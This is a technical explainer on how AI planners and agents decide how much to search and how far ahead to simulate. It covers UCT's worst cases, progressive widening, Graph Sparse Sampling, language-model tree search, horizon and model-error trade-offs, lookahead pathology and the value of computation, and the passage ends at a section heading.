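| Selection rule | Depth | Leaves in a full binary tree | Rollouts needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 16 | 65,536 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| UCT | 18 | 262,144 | a number with 2.9 trillion digits |
| UCT with √N bonus | 32 | 4.3 billion | 10³⁰⁸ |
| AlphaZero's rule | 20 | 1 million | 10⁷⁷ |

In each case, going through every leaf in order would be far quicker.

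The example is artificial in two ways. It contains no randomness, so a planner that remembers which endings it has seen can avoid the trap. The AlphaZero bound also assumes that the program's policy network rates both actions equally, so the network doesn't guide the search. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that such worst-case results don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of rollouts. Still, real tasks can have the same structure. Moving the web service to a new database might make it slower at every stage until the last one, and a planner that relies on averages could abandon the migration each time.

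Coquelin and Munos also proposed safer rules. One enlarges the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. Its regret (the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best leaf) grows roughly as (1 + √2)^D × √n after n rollouts in a tree of depth D. Another, Flat-UCB, treats every leaf as a separate option and has a regret bound that grows roughly as 2^D.

These rules prevent this failure but lose much of UCT's appeal. If every leaf in one half of the tree has reward 0 and every leaf in the other half has reward 1, UCT can exploit the pattern, but the rule with the enlarged bonus samples both halves almost equally for a time exponential in the tree's depth.

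### Considering fewer actions

UCT tries every action at a state once before it repeats any. That is impractical when an agent can issue thousands of different commands, and impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as the force of a motor. Progressive widening limits a state to about cN^α actions after N visits, where c is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1, so the tree grows deep first and widens slowly. With c = 2 and α = 0.5, the planner considers 20 actions after 100 visits and 200 after 10,000.

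Double progressive widening applies the same limit to random outcomes. The planner adds new outcomes at the permitted rate and otherwise returns to ones it has already sampled. Without this limit, a planner whose world model never produces the same state twice would start a new branch on every rollout and gather little information about states deeper in the tree.

The saving depends on the order in which the search adds actions to the tree. With the settings above, the search adds the 200th action on the list only on its 10,000th visit to a state, so it never tries that action at a state it reaches only 100 times.

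An agent can also use a trained policy or a language model to pick a few good actions and ignore the rest. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes a planner called Q\* that scores only the k actions its language model ranks highest, because an exhaustive search over possible next steps is intractable. In the running example, considering two operations instead of six shrinks the five-step tree from 2,000,718 simulated steps to 9,330, and the price from $4,001 to about $19. The agent would also need 1,555 calls to propose the operations, one for each state it expands. The number of simulated steps still grows exponentially with depth, but with a base of 6 instead of 18.

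*ToolTree* (2026), a planner for agents that use software tools, discards unpromising tool calls both before and after running them. Turning off either kind of pruning increased both the number of rollouts and the number of expanded states.

Proposals can also leave out the right action. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman give a formula for this risk. If each proposed action has a probability m of being close to a best one, K independent proposals all miss with probability (1 − m)^K. With m = 0.1, six proposals all miss 53% of the time, and the planner needs 44 to bring the risk below 1%. If a plan needs a good proposal at each of five steps, six proposals per step would include one at every step only about 2% of the time.

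A language model's proposals are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that fails to propose an option once will often fail to propose it again. If m is zero, more computation only lets the planner compare the wrong actions more precisely, and its results don't show that a better one was missing. One precaution is to draw candidates from several sources. In a spacecraft-landing experiment, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman combined a simple controller's action with altered versions of that action, random actions and a few actions chosen by experts.

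### Graph Sparse Sampling

Sparse sampling draws separate outcomes for every action at every state, which makes the tree branch. Graph Sparse Sampling (GSS), which Lev-Yehudi and Indelman published in July 2026, draws one set of next states per layer and uses it for all the actions in the layer above. It works as follows:

1. For each state in the current layer, the planner picks K candidate actions.
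2. It draws C next states from a single distribution, which it can fit to the places where promising actions lead.
3. It repeats this down to the horizon and gives each state in the last layer a leaf value.
4. It then works backward. For each state and action, it takes a weighted average over the C shared states of the reward plus the discounted value, and at each state it keeps the highest average.

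The planner weights each shared state by the probability that the action being evaluated leads to it, divided by the probability that the common distribution produces it. Suppose the website is fast in one shared state, and all customers have been logged out in another. Restarting the servers is fairly likely to log everyone out, while clearing the cache almost never does. The planner uses the same two states to evaluate both actions, but it gives the logout state much more weight when evaluating the restart.

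Each layer has C states at any depth, so H layers need only H × C states. The layers must be wider for longer horizons because errors accumulate. For a finite set of actions, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that a width proportional to H⁴ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The number of simulator queries then grows roughly as H⁵, and the number of operations for the weighted averages grows roughly as H⁹. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the queries by about 32 and the averaging work by about 512. In a sparse sampling tree, doubling the horizon roughly squares the work.

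The polynomial bound holds only if the shared states are reasonably likely under every action. The query bound grows with the square of the largest possible weight, and the bound on the averaging work grows with its fourth power. If the largest weight grows exponentially with the horizon, so do both bounds. If restarting the servers leads to states that the shared distribution hardly ever produces, the estimate for restarting depends on a few samples with huge weights.

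The planner must also be able to calculate the probability of each transition, but many simulators only produce samples. For these, GSS can blur the predicted states slightly so that they overlap, which is accurate only if similar states have similar values. When the planner samples actions from a continuous range, it must also have some chance of sampling one near a best action. A language model that describes web pages would probably fit these conditions poorly, because two descriptions of the same fault seldom match word for word and the probability of any exact description is tiny.

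Lev-Yehudi and Indelman tested GSS on three simulated control tasks. In one, the planner steers a point to a target while an outside rotation makes the controller that guides the search increasingly wrong. With 512 states per layer and 64 actions per state, the weighted averages for each full layer have 512 × 64 × 512 = 16.8 million terms, which can be computed in parallel. GSS took 0.2 seconds per decision without rotation and 0.6 to 0.7 seconds with it. It matched or beat two tree planners with progressive widening, which had between 0.01 and 1 second per decision. Under strong rotation, the tree planners were competitive only at the longest times.

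In the spacecraft-landing task, the tree planners' average results were best with short planning times and fell with longer ones. GSS reached high returns at a medium budget and maintained them at larger budgets. The third task, with a horizon of 20 steps, was to move a two-joint robot arm to a target. Every setting of GSS improved on the simple controller that guided it, but this test included no tree planner. With 24 actions per state, the smallest number tested, a full 20-step tree would have about 4 × 10²⁷ leaves.

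The timing comparison partly reflects the software. GSS ran as batched code for graphics processors, whereas the tree planners used a library in the programming language Julia. GSS depends on good proposals, since poor ones direct most of its computation to states that don't matter.

### Tree search with language models

Two systems from 2023 established this approach, even though language models are slow world models. RAP used a language model as the world model in Monte Carlo tree search, so each new predicted state required a call. LATS used one to propose actions and estimate how promising the resulting states were, which also required calls at every node.

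*GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026) tries to remove language model calls from the search. Its planner predicts the result of an action in up to three ways. It first looks for a written rule for the action's requirements and effects. If there is no rule, it uses the most frequent result in its execution logs, with a confidence that rises to 100% after ten observations. It calls a language model only if neither is good enough, and stores the answer for reuse.

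GATS also merges duplicate states. If clearing the cache and then adding a server leads to the same state as doing them in the opposite order, the planner stores that state once and continues from it once. With six operations whose order never matters and whose results are certain, the 7,776 possible five-step sequences lead to at most 252 different states. Merging saves nothing if every sequence leads to a different state, and it works poorly when states are described in free text unless the planner can recognize that two descriptions mean the same thing.

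On 100 synthetic tasks with dead ends and limited resources, GATS reached the goal every time with ten evaluations per decision and made no model calls while planning. With the same budget, LATS succeeded in 92% of the tasks. It made 37 model calls per task according to one table in the paper and about 60 according to another. An ordinary reason-then-act agent succeeded in 64%. On a second set of 120 synthetic tasks, modeled on coding, web navigation and similar work, GATS succeeded in 100%, LATS in 88.9% and the reason-then-act agent in 23.9%.

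This comparison strongly favors GATS. Williams and Nowicki supplied the rules for every action, and GATS made all its predictions from them, whereas LATS had to guess the effects of actions with a language model. Williams and Nowicki acknowledge this asymmetry. A simple baseline that used breadth-first search to find the best next state also solved all 100 tasks, so the tasks hardly test whether the more elaborate search is necessary. The paper lists Llama 3.2 as the language model for the other methods, but its command for reproducing the results selects a backend called "mock", so it is unclear how far the LATS figures reflect a real model.

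Williams and Nowicki project that, without supplied rules, about 10% of predictions would need a language model. GATS expanded 167 nodes per task, so it would make about 17 calls per task, or fewer if some answers were already stored. The number could be much higher, because the planner also estimates the value of each state by searching for the shortest route to the goal. That inner search grows exponentially in the worst case, and Williams and Nowicki call it impractical beyond about 20 actions and 10 steps without pruning.

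#### When more search makes the answer worse

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaZero's search to the reasoning steps of a language model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem to 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. The search concentrated on a few early favorites and chose its next step largely by how often it had visited each candidate, so extra rollouts reinforced those early choices.

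The team replaced this rule with sequential halving, which fixes the number of rollouts in advance and divides them into rounds. With 24 rollouts and eight candidates, the planner first gives each candidate one rollout and drops the worse half. It then gives each of the remaining four candidates two rollouts, drops half again, and gives each of the last two four rollouts. The new version also adds random noise to the initial ranking. It scored 57.9% at the medium budget and 58.4% at the large one. This gain is smaller than the variation between settings, so it is safer to conclude only that extra search no longer lowered the score. In an ablation, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7%, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7%.

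The model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. The decline could still occur in any planner that relies on a flawed value estimate, because more search gives the planner more chances to find a state whose estimated value is too high.

#### Planners that take cost into account

Most tree searches check the budget only to see whether it has run out, so a planner may spend its last tokens opening new branches and have no finished plan to return. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* describes BG-MCTS, which explores widely at first. As the remaining budget shrinks, it concentrates on improving and completing the answers it has, and opens fewer new branches near the top of the tree.

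Many planners also treat all actions as equally expensive. A search can include their prices by ranking each partial plan n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. This is the formula of A\*, a classic search algorithm. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, A\* finds a cheapest plan, and the closer h is to the truth, the fewer partial plans it has to examine. An h of zero gives no guidance toward the goal.

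The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* describes ToolChain\*, which uses this formula for language agents with tools. ToolChain\* calculates a step's "cost" from scores of how good the step looks, so a plan with a low "cost" could still include an expensive purchase. A planner meant to save money needs actual prices in g and a separate count of its own simulated steps.

### Why the planner still needs a stopping rule

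All these methods reduce a planner's expected work on suitable problems, but none of them limits the work on unsuitable ones. Alpha-beta pruning evaluates the full tree if the moves are badly ordered. UCT's formula determines where the next rollout goes, but not whether to run one. Progressive widening slows the addition of actions but never stops it.

In practice, the limit comes from separate numbers in the code. Williams and Nowicki allow ten evaluations per decision, 20 steps per plan and 500 states per value estimate, so the value estimates for one task can cover at most 10 × 20 × 500 = 100,000 states. This takes little compute because it uses written rules. If every state needed a language model call at the running example's 0.2 cents, the maximum would be $200 per task. The compute GSS needs is also predictable because the operator sets the number of layers, states and actions before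 the search starts.

An unusual incident can undermine several ways of reducing search at once. The web-service agent may have no rules or logs for a fault it has never seen, its language model may propose the wrong operations, and its value estimates may rank them badly. A search that continues until it finds a satisfactory plan would then use the most computation when its predictions are least reliable. Rules that compare the value of another simulation with the computation it requires can end such a search early, but they rely on estimates that may also be wrong. A fixed limit on simulated steps does not depend on those estimates.

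## How far ahead to simulate

A planner that stops simulating too early misses consequences that would have changed its decision, while one that continues too long spends compute on predictions that have drifted from reality. The best horizon depends on the discount factor, the quality of the value estimate at the leaves and the accuracy of the world model.

### What a planner misses when it stops

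Suppose a planner simulates H steps and ignores everything after them. The first reward it leaves out has a weight of γ^H, the next γ^(H+1), and so on. If no reward exceeds Rmax, the missing part is at most

γ^H × (Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + …) = γ^H × Vmax

where Vmax = Rmax / (1 − γ) is the largest possible return. This is the truncation error. With γ = 0.9 and Vmax = 10, it is at most 5.9 at H = 5 and 0.98 at H = 22. If the world model is exact and no reward is negative, the return that the agent loses by planning with this horizon can't exceed the same amount, even if it replans after every action.

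Each further step lowers this bound by only 10%, but in the running example it multiplies the work by about 18. A full tree of 22 steps would contain more than 10²⁷ simulated steps. Adding a leaf value usually reduces the error with less computation. If the leaf value is within e of the true value of the last state, the error is at most γ^H × e. At H = 5, a leaf value accurate to within 1 reduces the error bound from 5.9 to 0.59. Leaf values may be too high for one action and too low for another, so the loss on a single decision can be twice this bound, or about 1.2.

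*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner with a learned leaf value. In one control task, the planner collected much more reward with a horizon of 5 than with a horizon of 1, and the safety system intervened less often. With a horizon of 9, the planner eventually performed as well as it did with 5.

Lowering the discount factor, γ, also reduces how far ahead the planner looks. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent goes left if γ is very small or very large, but right for values in between. If a planner at this fork gradually looked further ahead, it would start with the correct choice, switch to the wrong one, and then switch back, so looking slightly further ahead doesn't always improve the decision.

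An agent that looks only a short way ahead particularly undervalues actions that gather information. In the running example, waiting for more logs takes time now and helps only later, when the agent picks the right repair. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that scores plans by reward alone with one that also counts the information gained. On two tasks that require several observations, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, counting information raised the success rate by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other.

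### The horizon effect

A planner with a fixed horizon can treat a bad outcome as avoided when it has only been delayed past that horizon. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist who wrote chess programs, described this as the horizon effect in 1973. A program that is about to lose a bishop may sacrifice a pawn, and then another, and still lose the bishop, because each sacrifice only pushes that loss just past the last move the program examines.

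The web-service agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a memory leak will bring the service down in three steps, at a cost of 20. Rolling back the release would fix the leak for 5, while each restart costs 1 and delays the outage by one step. A planner that looks three steps ahead finds that one restart moves the outage to the fourth step, which it doesn't simulate, so it ignores the outage's cost. It restarts the servers, but the outage is still three steps away when it next plans, so it restarts them again. After six restarts it has spent more than the rollback would have cost, and the leak is still there.

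A slightly longer horizon doesn't help. With a horizon of four, the planner needs two restarts to delay the outage past the horizon, and that plan still scores better than the rollback. Without discounting, the rollback starts to score best only at a horizon of eight, where delaying the outage past the horizon would take six restarts.

Chess programs reduce the problem with quiescence search, which continues through an exchange of pieces until the position is quiet. The web-service planner could similarly extend any rollout in which memory use is still rising. It could also lower the leaf value by the expected loss from an unfixed fault.

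### How model errors accumulate

Longer rollouts are useful only if their predictions are accurate enough. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a five-step rollout is entirely right 77% of the time, a ten-step rollout 60% and a twenty-step rollout 36%. For a twenty-step rollout to be entirely right 90% of the time, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of being right.

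Real errors vary in how much they matter. A wrong timestamp in a simulated log may not matter, but a wrong guess about which server has failed can put the model in a situation unlike anything in its training data, where further errors are more likely.

The simulation lemma turns errors in single steps into a limit on the error in a policy's value. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the best possible constants. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma uses two measures of model error:

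- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of a step.
- ε_T is the largest total difference between the true and predicted probabilities of the next states. If the model moves 5% of the probability to the wrong states, ε_T is 0.1, because those states have 5% too much and the others have 5% too little.

The value of any policy in the model then differs from its true value by at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

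The second term comes from errors in the model's transitions. At each step, the model assigns at most ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong states, and ending up in a wrong state changes the later return by at most 1/(1 − γ). These errors can occur at every step, and summing them with discounting gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The constants vary between papers. Some measure the transition error as total variation, which is half of ε_T, so the 2 in the denominator disappears. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, the second term doubles.

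With correct rewards, ε_T = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.5, and the largest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 495, which is useless because no return can exceed 100. The original proof adds another 5% error at every step, even after the model's predictions have become completely wrong.

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap between the true and predicted distributions of states. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. With ε_T = 0.1, this is 0.95^t, the same as in the simple calculation above. Their limit on the value error is

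1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which gives 3.1 for γ = 0.9 and 83 for γ = 0.99. No smaller limit is possible in general. Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it, in which the agent really stays in a rewarding state forever but the model predicts a 5% chance at each step of falling into a state with no rewards.

A planner can lose twice this amount, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one the planner chooses. Applying the overlap argument to only the first H rewards lets us compare this loss with the truncation error. The table uses γ = 0.9, ε_T = 0.1, correct rewards and no leaf value.

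| Horizon (H) | Overlap after H steps, at least | Loss from truncation, at most | Loss from model error, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 5.9 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 60% | 3.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 14 | 49% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 22 | 32% | 1.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| No limit | 0% | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The total is lowest at 14 steps, where the guaranteed overlap first falls below one half. It changes very little between 10 and 22 steps, so adding even a small penalty for computation would move the minimum toward 10 steps.

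### Why a shorter horizon can give better decisions

The table shows only worst cases, but the same pattern has appeared in experiments. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) measured success with a fixed discount factor of 0.99 and varied the discount factor used for planning. Lowering the planning discount factor works much like shortening the horizon.

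They explain the benefit as protection against overfitting. A model estimated from little data contains accidental patterns, and a planner that can choose among more policies is more likely to pick one that exploits them. With a planning discount of zero, only the immediate reward matters, so, barring ties, the same policy is best whatever the model predicts. The number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities grows with the discount. For a task with ten states and two actions, that number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

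The team's bound on the planning loss has one term that falls as the planning discount rises and another that grows. More data shrinks the second term, so the best discount increases. The bound is very loose, though. With rewards of at most 1 and a planning discount of 0.9, the first term alone is 90, while the largest possible return is 100.

The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, and estimated models from 5 to 50 recordings of ten steps each. The average best planning discount stayed below 0.65, far below the true discount of 0.99. The best discount rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual task.

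They also ran UCT on RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. The simulator was accurate, but a limited number of rollouts gives only a rough estimate of each action's value. Reward was highest at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of rollouts rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. A planner with a small budget may therefore do better with a shorter horizon even if its world model is perfect.

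Later work supports the main result. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that intermediate discounts worked best and that the best discount rose as the model became more accurate. In *POMRL* (2022), more data reduced the planning loss and lengthened the best horizon. When the model is accurate, the overfitting argument no longer applies. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) shows that the loss from a short horizon then depends on the structure of the task's rewards and transitions.

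*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) concludes that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't see the full state. This conclusion and the finding that gathering information requires a long horizon can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A short horizon limits the damage from a poorly estimated model, but it also hides the benefit of making several observations before acting. An operator with an unreliable model and a task that requires investigation faces both problems, and no general rule determines which is worse.

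One practical way to choose a horizon is to test several on held-out data. Jiang and colleagues did this for the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agent effectively plans. They split their recordings into three parts, planned with a model built from two, and evaluated the plan with a model built from the third. Discounts chosen this way performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every data size. The method can favor shortsighted policies when the validation set is small, because a model built from a few recordings contains too little randomness.

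#### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that uses short rollouts to train a policy instead of choosing the next action directly. MBPO repeatedly picks a state from recorded real experience, simulates k steps from there, and adds the results to the training data. Errors can accumulate for only k steps, however long the task is. A learned value estimate accounts for later rewards.

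On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule tested for MBPO increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping k at 1 retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet these produced worse policies than short ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a world model achieved in 3 million.

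The theory behind MBPO supports short rollouts less clearly than these results do. Taken literally, its first bound is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. Experiments then showed that the model predicted the results of new policies better when it had more training data. A revised bound that uses the model's error under the new policy is best with some simulation if that error is low enough.

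*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that rollouts can also be too short. In the extreme case, the agent learns to maximize only its immediate reward. MBPO's single-step rollouts avoid this because the value estimate accounts for later rewards.

The best rollout length may also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trains an estimate of how much error will accumulate from each state and uses it to set the horizon. This made learning more efficient than in the baselines. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) similarly modifies MBPO so that rollout length depends on where the model appears reliable.

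### Lookahead pathology

Deeper search can make decisions worse even with an exact world model, if the leaf values contain errors. Dana Nau and Donald Beal discovered this effect, known as lookahead pathology, around 1980 in artificial two-player games.

Suppose a player has three moves that all lose, and a leaf value wrongly rates each resulting position as winning 10% of the time. The planner takes the highest of the three ratings, so it wrongly rates the current position as winning if any one of them is wrong. With independent errors, this happens 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. With six moves, it happens 47% of the time. In both cases, searching one level deeper raises the error rate well above 10%. If nearby positions are similar, however, their ratings tend to be wrong together, and taking the highest adds less error.

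Searching deeper can sometimes lead to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that the effect was strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and leaf values that distinguish only a few levels of quality. It occurred in some situations in all three games tested: chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. But deeper search has generally made chess programs much stronger.

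The 8-puzzle has no opponent, so the pathology isn't limited to two-player games. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program looks for a route across a map. Researchers disagree about how to prevent it. One earlier analysis found that leaf values prevent it if they never overestimate the remaining distance, while another found that overestimates prevented it in the 8-puzzle.

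Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) proved in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that UCT can choose worse moves with more search, even if every leaf value is perfect. They studied artificial games in which, at critical positions, one move preserves a win and every other move loses. As the search goes deeper, the proportion of winning positions becomes nearly the same below the good move and below the bad ones, so a planner that averages over these positions has trouble telling the moves apart.

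For a search of 1,000 nodes, the proof requires UCT's exploration constant to be at least about 8,500, compared with 1.4 in the standard formula. A constant that large would make the planner spread its rollouts almost evenly. Pathology also occurred in the experiments, in a range of these games. Real chess has many critical positions. In 40–50% of the positions sampled, more than 90% of the alternative moves changed the result. This alone doesn't show that UCT plays them worse with more search, because the difficulty stays the same throughout the artificial games but varies in chess.

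*Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program that reached 33rd place in the world at Pokémon battles. Each extra turn it simulated required guesses about the opponent's choice, the hidden properties of the opponent's Pokémon and the game's random numbers. The developers concluded that looking too many turns ahead made the program worse, but that it still had to look ahead to some extent. This resembles the accumulation of model error more than Nau's pathology, so a better model of the opponent could help.

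### How much lookahead ordinary tasks need

Kearns and colleagues' binary tree shows that some tasks require an exponential search, but not that most do. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, examined 155 tasks from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. The tasks contained no randomness, and the team recorded every reachable state to calculate the best actions exactly.

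In 104 of the 155 tasks, the agent could act optimally with a simple rule. For each possible action, it calculates the average return from taking that action and then acting at random until the end. It takes the action with the highest average. In nearly all the other tasks, a few steps of exhaustive lookahead before the random actions were enough.

This property also helps explain which tasks learning algorithms can solve. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 tasks where the rule works, but in only 15 of the other 51.

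The team turned the rule into an algorithm called GORP. It tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random rollouts, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With A actions available, trying every sequence and running m rollouts for each takes A^k × m rollouts per decision. Laidlaw and colleagues define a task's effective horizon as the smallest possible value of

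k + log_A(m)

for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The logarithm converts the number of random rollouts into an equivalent number of steps of exhaustive search.

In a 50-step version of the Atari game Freeway with three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The planner needs to search only one step ahead exhaustively, and the other 9.2 steps correspond to about 25,000 random rollouts per action. PPO solved the game in fewer than 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound.

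The difference comes from how rewards guide the search. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task, as in the binary tree. If each correct action earns its own reward, the effective horizon is close to one step. It stays that short even if the agent receives all those rewards at the end, because the random rollouts run to the end and their returns include them.

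These results are good evidence that worst-case bounds aren't typical, but they don't mean that a planner can always stop after a few simulated steps. GORP searches only a few steps exhaustively, but its random rollouts continue to the end of the task, so they need an accurate simulator for all of it. The team also shortened the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps and left random outcomes and continuous actions for future work. Random actions may reveal much less in office software or on a live website, where they would rarely complete a task.

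### Choosing a new horizon at each step

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language agent choose before every action how many steps ahead to simulate. The agent can choose zero and act immediately. Otherwise, it simulates a single rollout instead of a tree. The world model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts.

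One version of the system needs no further training of the agent. It prompts the language model with the task and the history so far, and the language model chooses a whole number of steps to simulate, from zero to a maximum. The world model simulates those steps, and the agent reviews the result for progress or problems before choosing its real action.

The other version adds a small trainable layer that predicts the best horizon. Its training has three stages:

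1. For each step of an expert demonstration, the team simulates every allowed horizon. It measures how likely the agent is to choose the expert's action after seeing each rollout, and selects the horizon k with the highest log-probability minus 0.2k.
2. The agent learns to imitate both the expert's actions and these selected horizons.
3. The agent practices in the environment through reinforcement learning. From each reward it loses 0.2 for every simulated step and another 0.01 for every real step.

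In the first stage, an extra simulated step must raise the probability of the expert's action by a factor of at least 1.22, for example from 50% to 61%. The labels may exaggerate the benefit of simulation because the rollouts follow the expert's own actions, so even one step may reveal the answer. The third stage can correct this because the agent then simulates its own actions. In that stage, the penalty for simulating five steps cancels out the environment's largest possible reward for a step, which is 1.

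Without the third stage, success on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 88.57% to 71.42%, close to the 70.71% of an agent that only imitated the experts.

In another test, which used fixed horizons on ALFWorld, success rose as the horizon increased to three simulated steps before each action, then fell at longer horizons, while token use kept rising sharply. The facts in the predicted states became less accurate as the horizon increased. This is consistent with accumulating model errors, although longer simulated histories could also have distracted the agent. The peak at three steps comes from one benchmark and one world model, so it isn't a general recommendation.

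The adaptive agent succeeded more often than agents with any fixed horizon and used fewer tokens than those with longer horizons. It also did better than agents that picked their horizons at random, so the benefit came from choosing when to look further, not just from varying the horizon. Before training, it solved 41.43% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 28.57% for RAP, which uses tree search. It used 25% of the extra tokens that always simulating to the maximum horizon would require, while RAP used 42%.

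Some of this improvement might have come from extra computation alone, so the team compared the agent with others that used a similar number of tokens but had no world model. The best of these generated several candidate actions and selected one. It solved 36.42% of the tasks without training and 78.14% with training, which is about 5 and 10 percentage points lower than the agent that used simulation. There were only 140 test tasks, so the 5-point difference is about seven tasks and could be due to chance.

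A larger world model didn't always lead to better planning. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no special training, gave worse results than the much smaller models trained on ALFWorld, though the gap narrowed once the agent had learned to use DeepSeek's predictions.

Even with adaptive horizons, the trained agent was slow. A typical decision took 14.2 seconds, including 7.8 seconds of simulation, and one decision in a hundred took more than 44.7 seconds. The maximum horizon was five steps on ALFWorld and eight on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments with longer tasks. The team set these maximums and the 0.2 penalty by hand. The penalty is the same for every simulated step, regardless of how many tokens the step uses or how serious a wrong action would be.

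## When another simulation is worth its cost

A planner can compare the resources each simulation would use with what the agent could gain from it, whereas Imagine-then-Plan applies the same penalty to every simulated step. The gain comes from making a better decision, so even an accurate rollout is worth nothing if the agent would take the same action whatever the result.

### The value of computation

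The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out this comparison in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning means reasoning about which computations to perform. Russell and Wefald treated a computation as a kind of action, which takes time and resources and pays off only through the real action that follows. The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the decision minus the computation's cost:

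VOC(c) = E[maxₐ Q′(a)] − maxₐ Q(a) − cost(c)

Q(a) is the agent's current estimate of the value of action a, and Q′(a) is its estimate after computation c. E is the average over c's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The agent should keep computing while some computation has a positive VOC, and act when none does.

If the estimates are right on average, the expected improvement from another simulation is never negative, because the agent can always keep its original choice. The only reason to stop is then the resources the simulation would use, which can outweigh the improvement. In *Dynamic Thinker* (2025), Wang gives the example of a chess program that searches the entire game tree. It would play perfectly, but most of its moves would take longer than the age of the universe.

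#### A rollout that could change the choice

Suppose the web-service agent has narrowed its options to rolling back the release or restarting the servers. Each five-step rollout ends with the service either repaired or still slow, and a repair is worth $1,000. Rolling back worked in 11 of 20 rollouts (55%), and restarting worked in 2 of 4 (50%), so the agent would currently choose to roll back.

One more rollout of the restart has an estimated 50% chance of success. A success would raise the restart's record to 3 of 5 (60%), and the agent would switch to it. A failure would lower the record to 2 of 5 (40%), and the agent would roll back as planned. The expected chance of a repair is therefore 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 55% = 57.5%. This is 2.5 percentage points better than acting now, an improvement worth $25.

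The rollout takes 45 seconds and uses one cent's worth of tokens, which is too little to affect the decision. If the slow service loses $10 a minute, the delay costs $7.50, so the VOC is about $17.50 and the agent should run the rollout. If it loses $50 a minute, the delay costs $37.50 and the agent should act immediately.

#### A rollout that could not

Now suppose restarting has worked in 20 of 40 rollouts. The estimate is still 50%, but another success would raise it only to 21 of 41, or 51.2%. No result of a single rollout can change the choice, so the VOC is just the cost, −$7.51.

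The value of another simulation also depends on which action the agent simulates. With the original figures, another rollout of the rollback would be useless, because even a failure would leave its record at 11 of 21 (52.4%), still ahead of the restart. Simulating the restart, which the agent has tested less, would be useful.

These calculations use simulated success rates in place of real ones. If the world model's success rate for restarts is too high, more rollouts will make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

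### The regress objection

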